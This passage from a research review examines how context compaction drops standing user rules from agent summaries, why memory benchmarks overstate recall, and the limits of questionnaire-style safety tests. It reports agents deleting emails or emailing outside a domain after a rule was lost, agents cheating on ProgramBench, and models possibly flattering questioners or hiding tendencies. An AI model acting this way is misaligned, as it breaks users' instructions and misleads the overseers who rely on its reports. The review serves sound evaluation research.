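The summaries preserved 81% of the constraints. They omitted only 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as "pause for review between phases", and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as "don't touch X". A second judge, a model from another company, put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, but it also found that feature requirements were lost least often and the other two categories much more often.

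Feature requirements are more likely to survive summarisation, because a half-built feature leaves traces in the code and in the plan for the remaining work. A rule such as "Do not edit the billing module" leaves no trace in the billing code when the agent obeys it. In the web shop example, this rule is a scope exclusion, the category with the highest rate of loss.

### From a missing rule to a broken one

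Losing a rule does harm only if the agent later has a reason to break it. Chen (2026) created that situation in *Governance Decay*. In one scenario, a company tells an agent never to send email outside its own domain. The agent then works through a series of harmless requests, the scaffold compacts the history to a very short summary, and the user asks the agent to email a contract to an external lawyer. A program checks the recipient in the agent's tool call, so no judge has to interpret the result.

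The study tested seven models in nine such scenarios. When the full history included the rule, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. When they had never received the rule, they carried out the forbidden action in 47% of runs.

| Model | Rule in full history | After compaction | No rule given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0% | 59% | 48% |
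| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 30% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 4% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 44% |

Each percentage comes from 27 runs, so small differences mean little. DeepSeek's 59% and 37%, for example, differ by only six runs. Chen suggests that a summary without the rule may be worse than no rule, because it presents the forbidden action as an ordinary unfinished task, but there are too few runs to establish that.

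Chen tested whether the missing rule was responsible by dividing runs according to whether the shortened context still contained it. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. Some of these runs had planted text meant to interfere with the summary. In a separate check of 81 compaction episodes, three judges voted on whether the rule had survived. The violation rate was 0% when they judged that it had and 40% when they judged that it hadn't.

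An experiment with GLM-5.1 supports the same explanation more directly. The model never broke the rule with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen removed the rule from the summary, and in none when Chen put it back. The two summaries differed only in the rule, so its absence caused the violations.

The effect of compaction also depended on the kind of rule. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies that a model could not infer from its general training, such as a $100 spending limit or an English-only rule for emails. It raised them by 6 points for actions that many models refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. A test that covers only obviously harmful actions could therefore miss the problem.

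Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found a similar pattern in a more natural setting. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30.

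Overall, the summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions and lost it in 75. The agent deleted emails in 8% of the sessions where the instruction survived and 37% of those where it did not. The "continue" message came only after compaction, and an agent might take it as permission, so comparing the periods before and after compaction doesn't isolate the effect of the summary.

### When the occasion never arises

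The connection between missing rules and violations is harder to detect in less contrived work. Salle and colleagues checked whether their ProgramBench agents broke a rule more often after a summary omitted it, excluding runs in which an agent had broken a rule before the first compaction. They counted each rule between one compaction and the next as one case. Agents broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the summary omitted it and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary still stated it. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 missing constraints (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%), counting only constraints that came up again. Violations were more common for missing rules in both comparisons, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

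This is consistent with Chen's results. Every run in Chen's scenarios ends with a request that the rule forbids, whereas half of the missing constraints in the real sessions never came up again. How often an agent breaks a rule depends on how often the rule applies, as well as on whether the agent can see it.

Agents sometimes break rules that are still visible to them, so compaction cannot explain every violation. Claude Opus 4.6 kept the rules in its summaries better than the other models did. Yet in 10 of the 12 ProgramBench runs in which it cheated, it broke a rule before any compaction, while the user's original message was still in full view, typically within the first 30 or so steps.

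When Salle and colleagues gave every rule-breaking run a score of zero, the average score fell as the number of compactions rose, although the ordinary task score stayed flat. The adjusted average was 0.28 below the ordinary one in runs with 32 or more compactions, and 0.03 below in runs with none. But runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more chances to cheat, and each group had few violations. The result is a reason to score rule-keeping separately, but it doesn't prove that compaction caused the cheating.

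### The summariser and the agent

The same model usually writes the summary and then acts on it. If it breaks a rule after compaction, the cause may be how it summarises or how it acts. To separate these, Chen had three models write summaries and gave each summary to all three models as agents. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule in 15 runs of each pairing of summariser and agent.

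| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM rarely broke the rule when it worked from its own summary, mainly because its summaries retained the rule. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in 53% of runs. DeepSeek, the worst agent in this test, broke the rule in only 13% of runs when GLM wrote the summary.

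The choice of summariser affected the violation rate more than the choice of agent did. Averaged over the three agents, the rate was 9% with GLM's summaries and 60% with DeepSeek's. But the agent also mattered, because when an agent can't see a rule, its behaviour depends on its own defaults. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate varied from 33% to 93% depending on the agent, a wide range even for groups as small as 15. Chen's conclusion that violations follow the summariser and not the agent is therefore slightly too strong.

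The finding matters for scaffolds that use a second, cheaper model to write summaries. A company could test its main model thoroughly, then switch to a cheaper summariser and get an agent that breaks more rules, which tests of the main model alone would not reveal.

When Chen cut the permitted summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

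### Putting the rule back

Chen's fix keeps rules out of the summary. The scaffold copies them to a separate store and inserts them word for word into the context after every compaction, which takes about 47 tokens each time. In the main experiment, the fix reduced violations to 0% for all seven models.

Repeating a rule could make an agent overcautious, so Chen also tested whether agents would still take permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or making a purchase below the limit. Agents with the reinserted rule completed 99% of these actions, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in their full history.

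A scaffold can get the same protection by never removing the text that contains the rule. In Chen's tests, violations did not rise when the rule was in a system message that the scaffold preserved, but they rose by 50 points when it was an ordinary user instruction. Always keeping the oldest turn also worked, because that turn contained the rule, but this method would not protect a rule that the user added later, for example at step 20.

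The scaffold first has to recognise that a message contains such a rule. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any standing constraint to a list, which the scaffold attached to the summary. The list captured between 90% and 95% of the constraints in their three sets of conversations. Since the model reads only user messages, it would miss a rule in a project document that the agent opened during the run.

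Restating a rule does not always undo the effects of a bad summary. In the email experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 in 100 to 13. The restated rule may have failed in some sessions because it conflicted with a false account of the task. In one example, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a job of deleting promotional email and spam. Chen's scenarios, by contrast, ended with a new request and a rule that plainly prohibited it.

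### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

Wang and colleagues report that compaction preserved 17% of constraints on average, while Salle and colleagues found that it preserved 81% in real coding sessions. Both groups checked whether a constraint was still present in the summary, but on very different material.

In their main tests, Wang and colleagues put each constraint in the first user message of a history about 100,000 tokens long. They made most of these histories by joining separate conversations, more than 100 at a time for ordinary chats, so a constraint such as always showing a draft before sending an email might have nothing to do with the text that followed. In the coding sessions, users had stated the constraints for the work they were doing, possibly shortly before the compaction. More than a third of these constraints were feature requirements, which summaries rarely omit.

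But artificial histories don't account for the whole gap. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, using the records of agents that had worked on those issues. No method preserved more than 28.6% of the constraints.

Differences between models are a likely cause. Wang and colleagues mainly tested open models, including gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the small Gemma-4-E4B, while the 44 coding sessions came from Claude Code and involved other models. Wang and colleagues also tested two methods that don't write a summary, one that keeps the last five turns and one that deletes less informative words. Both lost nearly every constraint in the joined histories.

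How many rules a summary keeps can depend heavily on the model. In the ProgramBench results, with the same scaffold, prompt and judge, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules in its average summary and GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%. That gap is wider than the one between the two studies.

The amount of compression probably also contributed. As Wang and colleagues increased the history from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the summaries stayed about the same length. In their tool-use conversations, the share of constraints that survived fell from around 90% to much lower levels. A summary of the same length has to leave out more of a longer history, and an instruction from the first message is easy to omit.

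The scaffold's summary prompt and the rule's position also affected whether a rule survived. In the tool-use and research histories, one prompt preserved an average of 14.5 percentage points more of the rules than another. Rules near the end of the history usually survived more often than rules near the beginning. Adding "This is an important constraint" helped somewhat, raising the survival rate for one summariser from 24% to 38%.

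Differences between judges probably matter less. Salle and colleagues counted a constraint as preserved if the summary stated or clearly implied it, while Wang and colleagues asked whether its meaning was present. When Salle and colleagues changed judges, their estimate of the share of constraints that survived fell only from 81% to about 76%.

So neither 17% nor 81% is a general survival rate for instructions. To find out whether its own rules will survive, a company has to check summaries written by its chosen model, with its own prompt, for runs as long as its own. The two studies agree that instructions about how to work are among the most likely to disappear. These process constraints had the lowest survival rate with every summariser that Wang and colleagues tested.

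### What a question that restates the rule can measure

Suppose an agent reaches a point where it could break a standing constraint. Let q be the probability that the rule is still in its context. Let v₁ be the probability that it breaks the rule if it can see it, and v₀ the probability if it cannot. The overall probability of a violation at that point is then

V = q·v₁ + (1 − q)·v₀.

The short question about the billing module sets q to 1, so it could estimate only v₁, even if it were perfectly realistic. In a real run, q depends on the summariser, the prompt, the length of the run and where the user stated the rule.

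Chen's results show that V can be much higher than v₁. When the rule was in view, v₁ was zero for all seven models, so they would have scored the same on a question of this kind. After compaction, their violation rates ranged from 0% to 59%. The rule was missing in 63 of the 81 compaction episodes that three judges checked, and agents performed the forbidden action in 40% of those 63. The formula gives V = 0.78 × 0.40, or about 31%, close to the 30% measured in the main experiment.

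Salle and colleagues found a 37% loss for scope exclusions, and Chen found a 40% violation rate for missing rules. If we apply these figures to the billing case and assume the agent always obeys the rule when it can see it, V is about 15% when the agent meets the rounding bug after one summary. The risk estimated from the short question would be zero. The two figures come from different models and scaffolds, so the 15% is only a rough illustration.

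A short question can detect the problem if it follows a real summary and does not restate the rule. Wang and colleagues asked such questions, each with two possible answers, one of which complied with the user's earlier constraint. After ordinary compaction, models chose the compliant answer about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the scaffold attached its separate list of constraints, they chose it 93% to 96% of the time. Only the text before the questions differed between the two cases.

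## Recalling a stored fact and using it in a task

Retrieved memory can preserve details that a summary would omit, but a detail affects the run only if it is back in the context when the agent needs it. Most memory tests consist of direct questions about stored facts, and the best systems now answer more than 90% of them correctly. But agents with memory often complete a fifth or fewer of the tasks whose later parts depend on earlier ones, though memory failures are only part of the reason.

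### From a stored note to a correct action

Suppose the web shop's agent learns at step 20 of the date migration that the warehouse system accepts only dates with the day first. At step 180, when that exchange has long since left the context, the agent writes the code that sends orders to the warehouse. To use the right format, it depends on six operations:

1. Deciding what to store. At step 20, the agent or its scaffold has to recognise that the detail may matter later.
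2. Storing it. The note has to be accurate and survive later edits.
3. Noticing the need. At step 180, something has to prompt a search of the notes.
4. Forming a query. A search for "order export" may miss a note filed under "date formats".
5. Retrieving the right entry. The store may also contain an older note that gives a different format.
6. Applying it. The agent has to use the format everywhere in the new code.

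A memory quiz would include a question such as "Which date format does the warehouse system accept?" The agent does not have to notice for itself that there is something to recall, because the question makes this clear. The question also contains good search terms, and the agent only has to repeat the fact.

Some invented probabilities show how much the noticing can matter. Let storage succeed with probability 0.95 (including the decision to store), noticing with 0.7, retrieval with 0.9 (including the query) and application with 0.9, each given that the earlier operations succeeded. The agent then uses the fact correctly in the task with probability

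0.95 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.54.

If a question prompts the recall, the factor for noticing becomes 1:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.77.

Perfect retrieval would raise the prompted figure from 0.77 to 0.86, but the task figure only from 0.54 to 0.60. Raising the chance of noticing from 0.7 to 0.95 would lift the task figure to 0.73 and leave the quiz score unchanged. The gap also grows with the number of facts. If a task needs five independent facts, the agent gets all five right 4.5% of the time without prompts and 27% of the time with them.

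### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

LoCoMo is one of two quizzes that dominate research on agent memory. It has 10 long conversations and 1,986 questions written by people, according to *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026). *MemRefine* (2026) lists five kinds of question: single-hop (one fact), multi-hop (several facts combined), temporal, open-ended and counterfactual. Developers often report results for only four of these categories, which leaves 1,540 questions. Because the categories differ greatly in size, *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) recommends averaging the category scores so that easy questions don't hide weak reasoning.

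LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's chats over many sessions. It tests whether a system can keep track of facts that change and resolve contradictions between sessions. *Mnemon* (2026) reports that the history in its common "S" version is about 105,000 tokens, compared with about 21,600 for a LoCoMo conversation. Many current models could read either history in full without a memory system.

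The highest scores come from developers' own reports. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) claims 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, and calls both tests nearly saturated. *Mnemon* compares its system with 14 others that used the same answering model. On LoCoMo, its own system scored 91.7%, MemOS scored 88.8%, and the rest scored at most 83.5%. On LongMemEval-S, MemOS scored highest, at 89.2%. Scores from different reports are not directly comparable. For example, Zep, a commercial memory system, scored 79.8% on LongMemEval-S in *Mnemon* but 71.2% on LongMemEval in *Agent Zero Memory*.

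Quiz scores depend on the answering model as well as the memory system. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system scored 58% on LongMemEval with Qwen-3.5-9B and 66% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek scored 67% when it read the whole history instead. A model that scores high with a memory system might therefore do as well without one.

### When nobody asks for the fact

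*Keep It InMind* (2026) tests memory systems with direct questions about a stored fact and with requests that depend on the fact without mentioning it. After 38 sessions on other subjects, most systems still recalled the fact almost perfectly when asked directly, and one, A-Mem, did so every time. When the request was indirect, the fact reached the answering model's context in only 0.8% to 12% of runs, depending on the memory system and the search model. In one case, a system recalled a user's tree-nut allergy when asked, then recommended macarons, which contain almonds.

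The failure may occur because these systems search for stored text that resembles the request, and a request for a dessert has little in common with a note about an allergy. An agent that searches before every reply doesn't have to notice when a search is needed, but it still has to come up with the right query.

An agent that has to decide for itself when to search its memory may never do so. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) gave a coding agent four relevant notes, working memory tools and instructions to use them. The agent made no memory calls in 114 turns. When the scaffold put the notes into the context automatically, agents began to look up more entries and correct outdated ones. The study had few runs, and all 12 graded runs passed their tests, so it does not show that ignoring the memory harmed the work.

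Models still struggle to use earlier facts when the whole history is in their context. *T-Mem* (2026) tested models on LoCoMo and on LoCoMo-Plus, a variant in which the system has to connect a new message with an earlier one by association. Commercial models given the full conversation scored roughly 45 points lower on LoCoMo-Plus than on LoCoMo. They didn't have to retrieve anything, so they probably failed to recognize that an earlier remark was relevant.

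Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to carry out an intention later. *TriggerBench* (2026) tests it by ending a conversation with a message that is harmless by itself but calls for a reminder because of something the user said earlier. *PM-Bench* (2026) includes harder cases in which nothing visible signals that an action is due, so the agent has to remember to check. Regular prompts to check helped agents catch more of these cases but often caused more false alarms.

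A larger store also makes unprompted recall harder. In *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026), one method brought up the relevant memory in only 22% of cases when the store held 2,048 items, and in 29% when the store contained every passage relevant to the question. Irrelevant memories may also hurt performance. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, on a test of when to offer help, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower with each of three ordinary memory systems than with none.

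A model's internal state may contain a sign that it needs older information, even if it takes no action. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 72,912 decision points in agent runs by whether the agent needed evidence that was no longer in its context. They trained a simple classifier on the internal state of Qwen3.5-9B just before each action. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.765, compared with 0.549 for one that used data such as context length and number of turns. A scaffold might use this signal to trigger a search, but the result does not show that the model itself uses it.

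### MemoryArena

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) introduced MemoryArena, which tests an agent's memory by giving it tasks instead of questions. It has 701 tasks, with an average of about seven interdependent subtasks each. The agent does each subtask in a separate session with a fresh context, and a memory system carries information from one session to the next.

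There are four domains:

- Web shopping (150 tasks). The agent buys six products that have to be compatible. Each time, it chooses from five options, two of which don't fit its earlier purchases. Of the three that do, it has to find the cheapest, the most expensive or the best rated.
- Group travel (270 tasks). The agent starts with one traveller's finished itinerary and plans for five to eight more people. Someone may want to join another traveller for dinner, or stay at a hotel with a higher rating than another traveller's.
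- Web search (221 tasks). Each session adds a condition to a search, and the final answer has to satisfy them all.
- Formal reasoning (40 tasks in maths and 20 in physics). Experts with doctoral-level training split long derivations from research papers into linked questions, so that later results rely on earlier ones.

The researchers tested 13 setups. In four, a model received its full history at the start of every session. The other nine used a small GPT-5 model with either a dedicated memory system or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches stored text and adds the best matches to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of tasks that seven of the setups completed.

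| Setup | Shopping | Travel | Search | Maths | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, small GPT-5 model | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| Full history, Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 0 | 7 | 17 | 60 | 19 |
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 45 | 16 |
| Letta memory system | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 | 14 |
| Mem0 memory system | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 13 |
| RAG, search by keyword | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 | 17 |
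| RAG, search by meaning | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 |

The averages give 20 physics tasks as much weight as 270 travel tasks. If every task counts equally, the best average in the table, 20%, drops to about 10%.

MemoryArena contrasts these results with the near-saturated scores on LoCoMo. Mem0, for example, has a published LoCoMo score of 92.5% but averages 13% on MemoryArena. However, the two scores may come from different versions of Mem0 and different answering models, and MemoryArena's tasks are much harder than answering questions about a chat.

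In MemoryArena, the scaffold searches the memory at the start of each subtask and puts the results in the prompt, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents notice that they need to recall something. The low scores must therefore have other causes.

To see how much of the difficulty came from memory, the researchers took an agent that had its full history and gave it the correct results of all earlier subtasks, with short descriptions of how to solve them. Success rose from 26% to 42% in maths, from 6% to 11% in search, from 0% to 5% in travel and from 1% to about 3% in shopping. Better memory would therefore help, but most tasks still failed when the agent had nearly everything it needed, because research-level maths and itineraries with 30 slots are hard even with perfect memory.

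Completing every part of a task is also much harder than completing most parts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 79% of the purchases correctly but completed only 12% of the shopping tasks. If purchases were independent, a 79% success rate would get all six right 24% of the time. The actual figure is lower, probably because later purchases depend on more of the earlier ones. In another test, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 89% of the travel constraints but completed none of the group plans.

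The search results need separate treatment because the final session restates the whole original question, so an agent can answer it without having solved the earlier parts. The keyword system often did this, completing 28% of tasks but only 9% of subtasks. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) could not reproduce the original search figures from the published data, but it found similar results in shopping, where the only success in 150 tasks came from the agent with its full history.

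### Recalling the fact but not using it

In the travel tasks, an agent with its full history satisfied 48% of the constraints that did not depend on an earlier choice. It satisfied 15% of those with four links in their chain of dependencies, even though He et al. counted only cases where it had satisfied the earlier constraints. Every relevant choice was in the context, so storage and retrieval can't explain the decline.

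One traveller, Jasmine, wanted a breakfast that cost within 10% of another traveller's $48 lunch and had a higher rating. An agent with 20,000 characters of history chose a breakfast for $19. Letta reduced the history to 3,000 characters that included the price of the lunch, and its agent found a suitable breakfast for $45. In another case, Letta left out the date and starting point of the trip, and the agent looked for flights from the wrong city on the wrong day.

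*We Are What We Remember* (2026) examines a sample of 100 failures in conversations with fictional characters. The necessary fact was missing from the model's input in 36 cases and present but unused in 64. A system that retrieved every fact would therefore have prevented at most 36 of these failures, though the proportions may differ in other kinds of work.

An agent may also apply a fact that is no longer true. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 161 service tasks in which a simulated user returns over several sessions and changes plans or preferences. The agent can search earlier sessions and use tools to check the current situation. To pass, it must leave the database in the right state, give the right answer and make the required tool calls in the right order.

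The best model, Gemma4-31B, passed 78% of the tasks at least once in three runs but only 48% in all three. The most common failure was a missing tool call, usually one to check or retrieve information, such as a customer's membership benefits. The agents seemed to assume that what they knew from earlier sessions still held. An agent that remembers the old membership level would answer a quiz about the history correctly, but to complete the task it has to recognise that the level may have changed. The scoring is strict, however, because an agent that skips a required check fails even if it leaves the database in the right state.

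### Information the agent can find again

Whether a memory system helps depends first on whether the agent can recover the information another way. In *MEMGYM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on the same tasks with and without memory. The memory was a running summary or a structured record, so the comparison tests compaction more than search.

| Kind of work | Model | Type of memory | Success without memory | Success with memory |
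|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs (SWE-Gym) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Summary | 42.8% | 42.8% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | Summary | 22.3% | 19.1% |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Structured | 57.6% | 60.1% |
| Using websites (WebArena-Infinity) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary | 34.3% | 35.0% |
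| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Structured | 34.3% | 38.6% |

Like Salle and colleagues, Xu and colleagues attribute the coding results to files that the agent can reread. A customer-service agent can't easily recover what a customer said 30 turns ago, and a web page may not show which items the agent has already handled.

The explanation is plausible, but the gains are less certain than they look. The two τ²-bench comparisons used the same model and the same number of tasks, yet success without memory was 50.0% in one and 57.6% in the other. That 7.6-point difference is almost as large as the 8.7-point gain from adding a summary. The largest gain on website tasks was six tasks out of 140. Xu and colleagues also caution that memory changes an agent's later actions, so even a paired comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

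### One fact or the whole chain

Searching a store works best when a few entries are enough. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where they are not, using logs of a puzzle in which an agent must identify a hidden Pokémon. After each wrong guess, the agent learns which attributes match and whether the numerical ones are too high or too low. The researchers generated logs of 32,000 to 4 million tokens and asked questions about them, such as how often a value had appeared or which candidate satisfied all the clues.

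Fang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B four kinds of memory: standard RAG, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS. The model did better without them at most lengths, although MemoryOS had a small lead at 32,000 tokens. They suggest a likely explanation is that retrieval missed some of the clues the model needed, since each clue can rule out candidates that the others leave open. If an answer needs ten clues and a search has a 95% chance of finding each one, it finds all ten only about 60% of the time. They also suspect that the memory systems handled structured tool results badly.

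This still tested prompted recall, since the questions specified what to look for. When abstract codes replaced the names and attributes, almost every model scored near zero on finding the candidate that satisfied all the clues. With real Pokémon, the models may have relied partly on what they had learned in training.

GPT-4.1, tested without a memory system, also did worse when a question required reading more text. With 128,000 tokens of context, it correctly answered 68% of questions that required reading about 540 tokens of evidence, and 25% of those that required about 11,400. The questions differed in other ways too, so length may not account for the whole drop.

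The way a system organises its memory can matter more when a question depends on more linked facts. On MemGym's research questions, keyword search scored 0.81 and A-Mem 0.71 when the answer depended on three linked facts. With five or six, keyword search fell to 0.43 and A-Mem to 0.52. A-Mem connects related notes when it stores them, which may help it find a fact that has little in common with the question. Without any memory, the score was 0.01. Xu and colleagues replaced real names and numbers with invented ones because models could otherwise answer many of the questions from their training.

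The length of the history also matters. MemoryArena's web search tasks produced the longest records, averaging 122,000 tokens per task, and most of the memory and RAG systems beat the full history on them. In shopping, where the records averaged about 42,000 tokens, none of these systems completed any tasks with the small GPT-5 model. This evidence is weaker because the search tasks restate the question.

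### Reminders at the right moment

A scaffold can take over the job of noticing by giving it to a second model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, built such a memory agent, which works alongside the main agent as follows:

1. Before each action, the memory agent reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own notes.
2. It updates the notes, which cover requirements, facts about the environment, and what the main agent has tried.
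3. It either writes a short reminder or stays silent.
4. The scaffold adds any reminder to the main agent's next prompt.

In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the database listed them as a regular member. Working alone, the main agent paid compensation based on that claim. When the main agent worked with the memory agent, the memory agent reminded it to rely on the verified record.

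With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-bench. Opus is the stronger model, so some of the gain may come from its judgment rather than from memory. When Opus assisted another copy of Opus, the gains were 2.4 points on Terminal-Bench (two of 85 tasks) and 2.5 points on τ²-bench (seven of 278 tasks).

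Wu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using Sonnet as the main agent on τ²-bench. The full system scored lower on retail tasks in this comparison, so the figures differ slightly from the main results.

| Setup | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Sonnet alone | 55.0% |
| All stored notes in view at every step | 58.6% |
| Mem0, with automatic retrieval | 60.8% |
| Reminders without stored notes | 60.8% |
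| Full memory agent | 61.2% |
| Stored notes and a reminder at every step | 61.5% |

The full system completed only about one more task than a version with no stored notes. Most of the benefit seems to come from a second model that watches recent events and comments on them, rather than from long-term storage. The notes may matter more in some domains. On airline tasks, the full system scored 78% and the version without notes scored 62%, but there were only 50 tasks, and on telecom tasks the version without notes did better. Showing the main agent every note helped less than selecting what to mention.

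The quality of the memory agent matters too. An untrained Qwen3.5-27B memory agent lowered the main agent's average score on a set of command-line tasks from 0.709 to 0.693. After training on good examples and then on task outcomes, it raised the score to 0.734. Success on Terminal-Bench, which was not part of the training, rose from 37.6% to 41.1%, or about three more tasks out of 85.

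## What a model says it would do and what it does as an agent

An agent can break a rule because the rule has dropped out of its context, but it can also break one that is still there. Many safety tests try to predict such behaviour by asking a model what it would do. In the web shop example, a tester would ask whether the model would edit the billing module against instructions, and use the answer to predict what it will do at step 180. Measurements so far give limited support to such predictions. When researchers asked 14 models about their own working habits, the models named their most common behaviour on only about half the questions, and each model's answers described other models almost as well as they described the model itself.

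### Two assumptions behind a safety questionnaire

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise what they call questionnaire-style assessments, in which researchers give a model a short description, usually of a hypothetical scenario, and infer broad tendencies such as safety from its reply. Most of these tests offer fixed answers. One item in TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, puts the model in the role of a babysitter and has it choose between keeping the child safe and entertained and exposing the child to something potentially lethal.

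Anyone who uses such answers to judge an agent makes two assumptions:

- Scaffold-generalization: the model's answers carry over to its behaviour in real situations when it runs inside a scaffold.
- Situation-generalization: its behaviour in some situations carries over to the other situations it will meet.

These can fail separately. An agent might treat the billing module exactly as its model said it would and still ignore a spending limit that the questions didn't cover. That would be a failure of situation-generalization, a risk for almost every safety test, including those that run real agents. A few trials can show that a car is safe to drive, because it will behave much the same on other roads. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that nobody can assume this of an agent, and that a few serious lapses are enough to make it unsafe. If one situation in a thousand leads to serious harm,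 a test of 100 randomly chosen situations has about a 90% chance of including none of the harmful ones.

Their main target is scaffold-generalization, which they consider a strong assumption that test designers rarely defend.

### How an answer could predict an action

A model's answer could predict its actions in two ways. The model might respond to a description of a situation as it would to the situation itself, or it might recognise that the description is hypothetical and correctly predict its own behaviour.

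The first possibility requires whatever drives the model's behaviour to be the same in both cases. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt this, and they cite evidence on each of the four differences they see between questions and runs:

- Inputs. Models often change their answers when the wording or format of a prompt changes but its meaning does not. If a model gives different answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer is a wrong forecast.
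- Outputs. With access to tools, one model answered 27.3% of a set of questions about time correctly, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools.
- Continual interaction. In one experiment, attackers who built up to a harmful request over several turns, referring back to the model's own replies, succeeded against GPT-4 56% of the time. A test with a single turn would not reveal this weakness.
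- Internal processing. A simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on Game of 24, a number puzzle, from about 7% to as much as 74%.

The tool and puzzle results show that a scaffold can change what a model is able to do, but they are weaker evidence that it changes what the model tends to do. The differences can also make an agent safer than its model's quick answers suggest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young themselves cite a training method that made models more resistant to harmful requests by teaching them to recall written safety rules and reason about them before responding. An agent that reasons before each action could benefit in the same way.

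A model's account of what it would do is reliable only if the model can predict its own actions and reports that prediction honestly. Its original training text can't include records of its behaviour, because the model did not exist when developers collected the text. Later training does little to reward accurate self-prediction. A short question also describes the situation vaguely. "You have found a bug in a forbidden module" fits thousands of real situations, and a good forecast would have to cover them all, including the rare ones in which the agent does something drastic.

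Even a model with this knowledge might not report it. It may give the answer it expects the questioner to like, or conceal a tendency that would count against it. It may also be playing a character whose answers have little to do with how the model acts in a scaffold.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge some evidence of self-knowledge in models. In one study, models trained on their own responses predicted those responses better than other models with the same training. In another, models that had learned to write insecure code could describe this tendency without being trained to describe it. But the self-prediction tasks, such as giving the second character of a response, were much easier than predicting a choice 180 steps into a run, and the advantage did not extend to tasks with longer outputs.

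Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe both their reasoning and their evidence as preliminary, and say that whether scaffold-generalization holds is an open empirical question.

### People's answers to moral dilemmas

People are also poor at predicting their own moral behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people's answers to a moral problem differed more from what they did when the description gave less context. Bostyn and colleagues found that people's answers to hypothetical trolley-style dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several, did not predict their decisions in a real dilemma.

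Expertise in ethics doesn't seem to bring what people do closer to what they say. In several studies, professional ethicists voted and replied to students' emails about as often as other academics, and they returned library books less often. In surveys, people also tend to misreport sensitive behaviour in ways that make them look better.

None of this shows that language models have the same gap. People have spent years observing themselves, which might make them better than a model at predicting their own behavior, but they also have reputations to protect. The comparison mainly shows that safety questionnaires for agents need to be checked against behavior, as psychological questionnaires are. Before psychologists use a questionnaire to measure extraversion, for example, they check that high scorers behave in a more extraverted way.

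### Habits that models report and habits they show

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of check to ordinary working habits. For example, when asked how to limit a child's tablet use, one agent first asks which device the child has, while another gives instructions for several devices. Neither is wrong, so the difference reflects tendency rather than ability.

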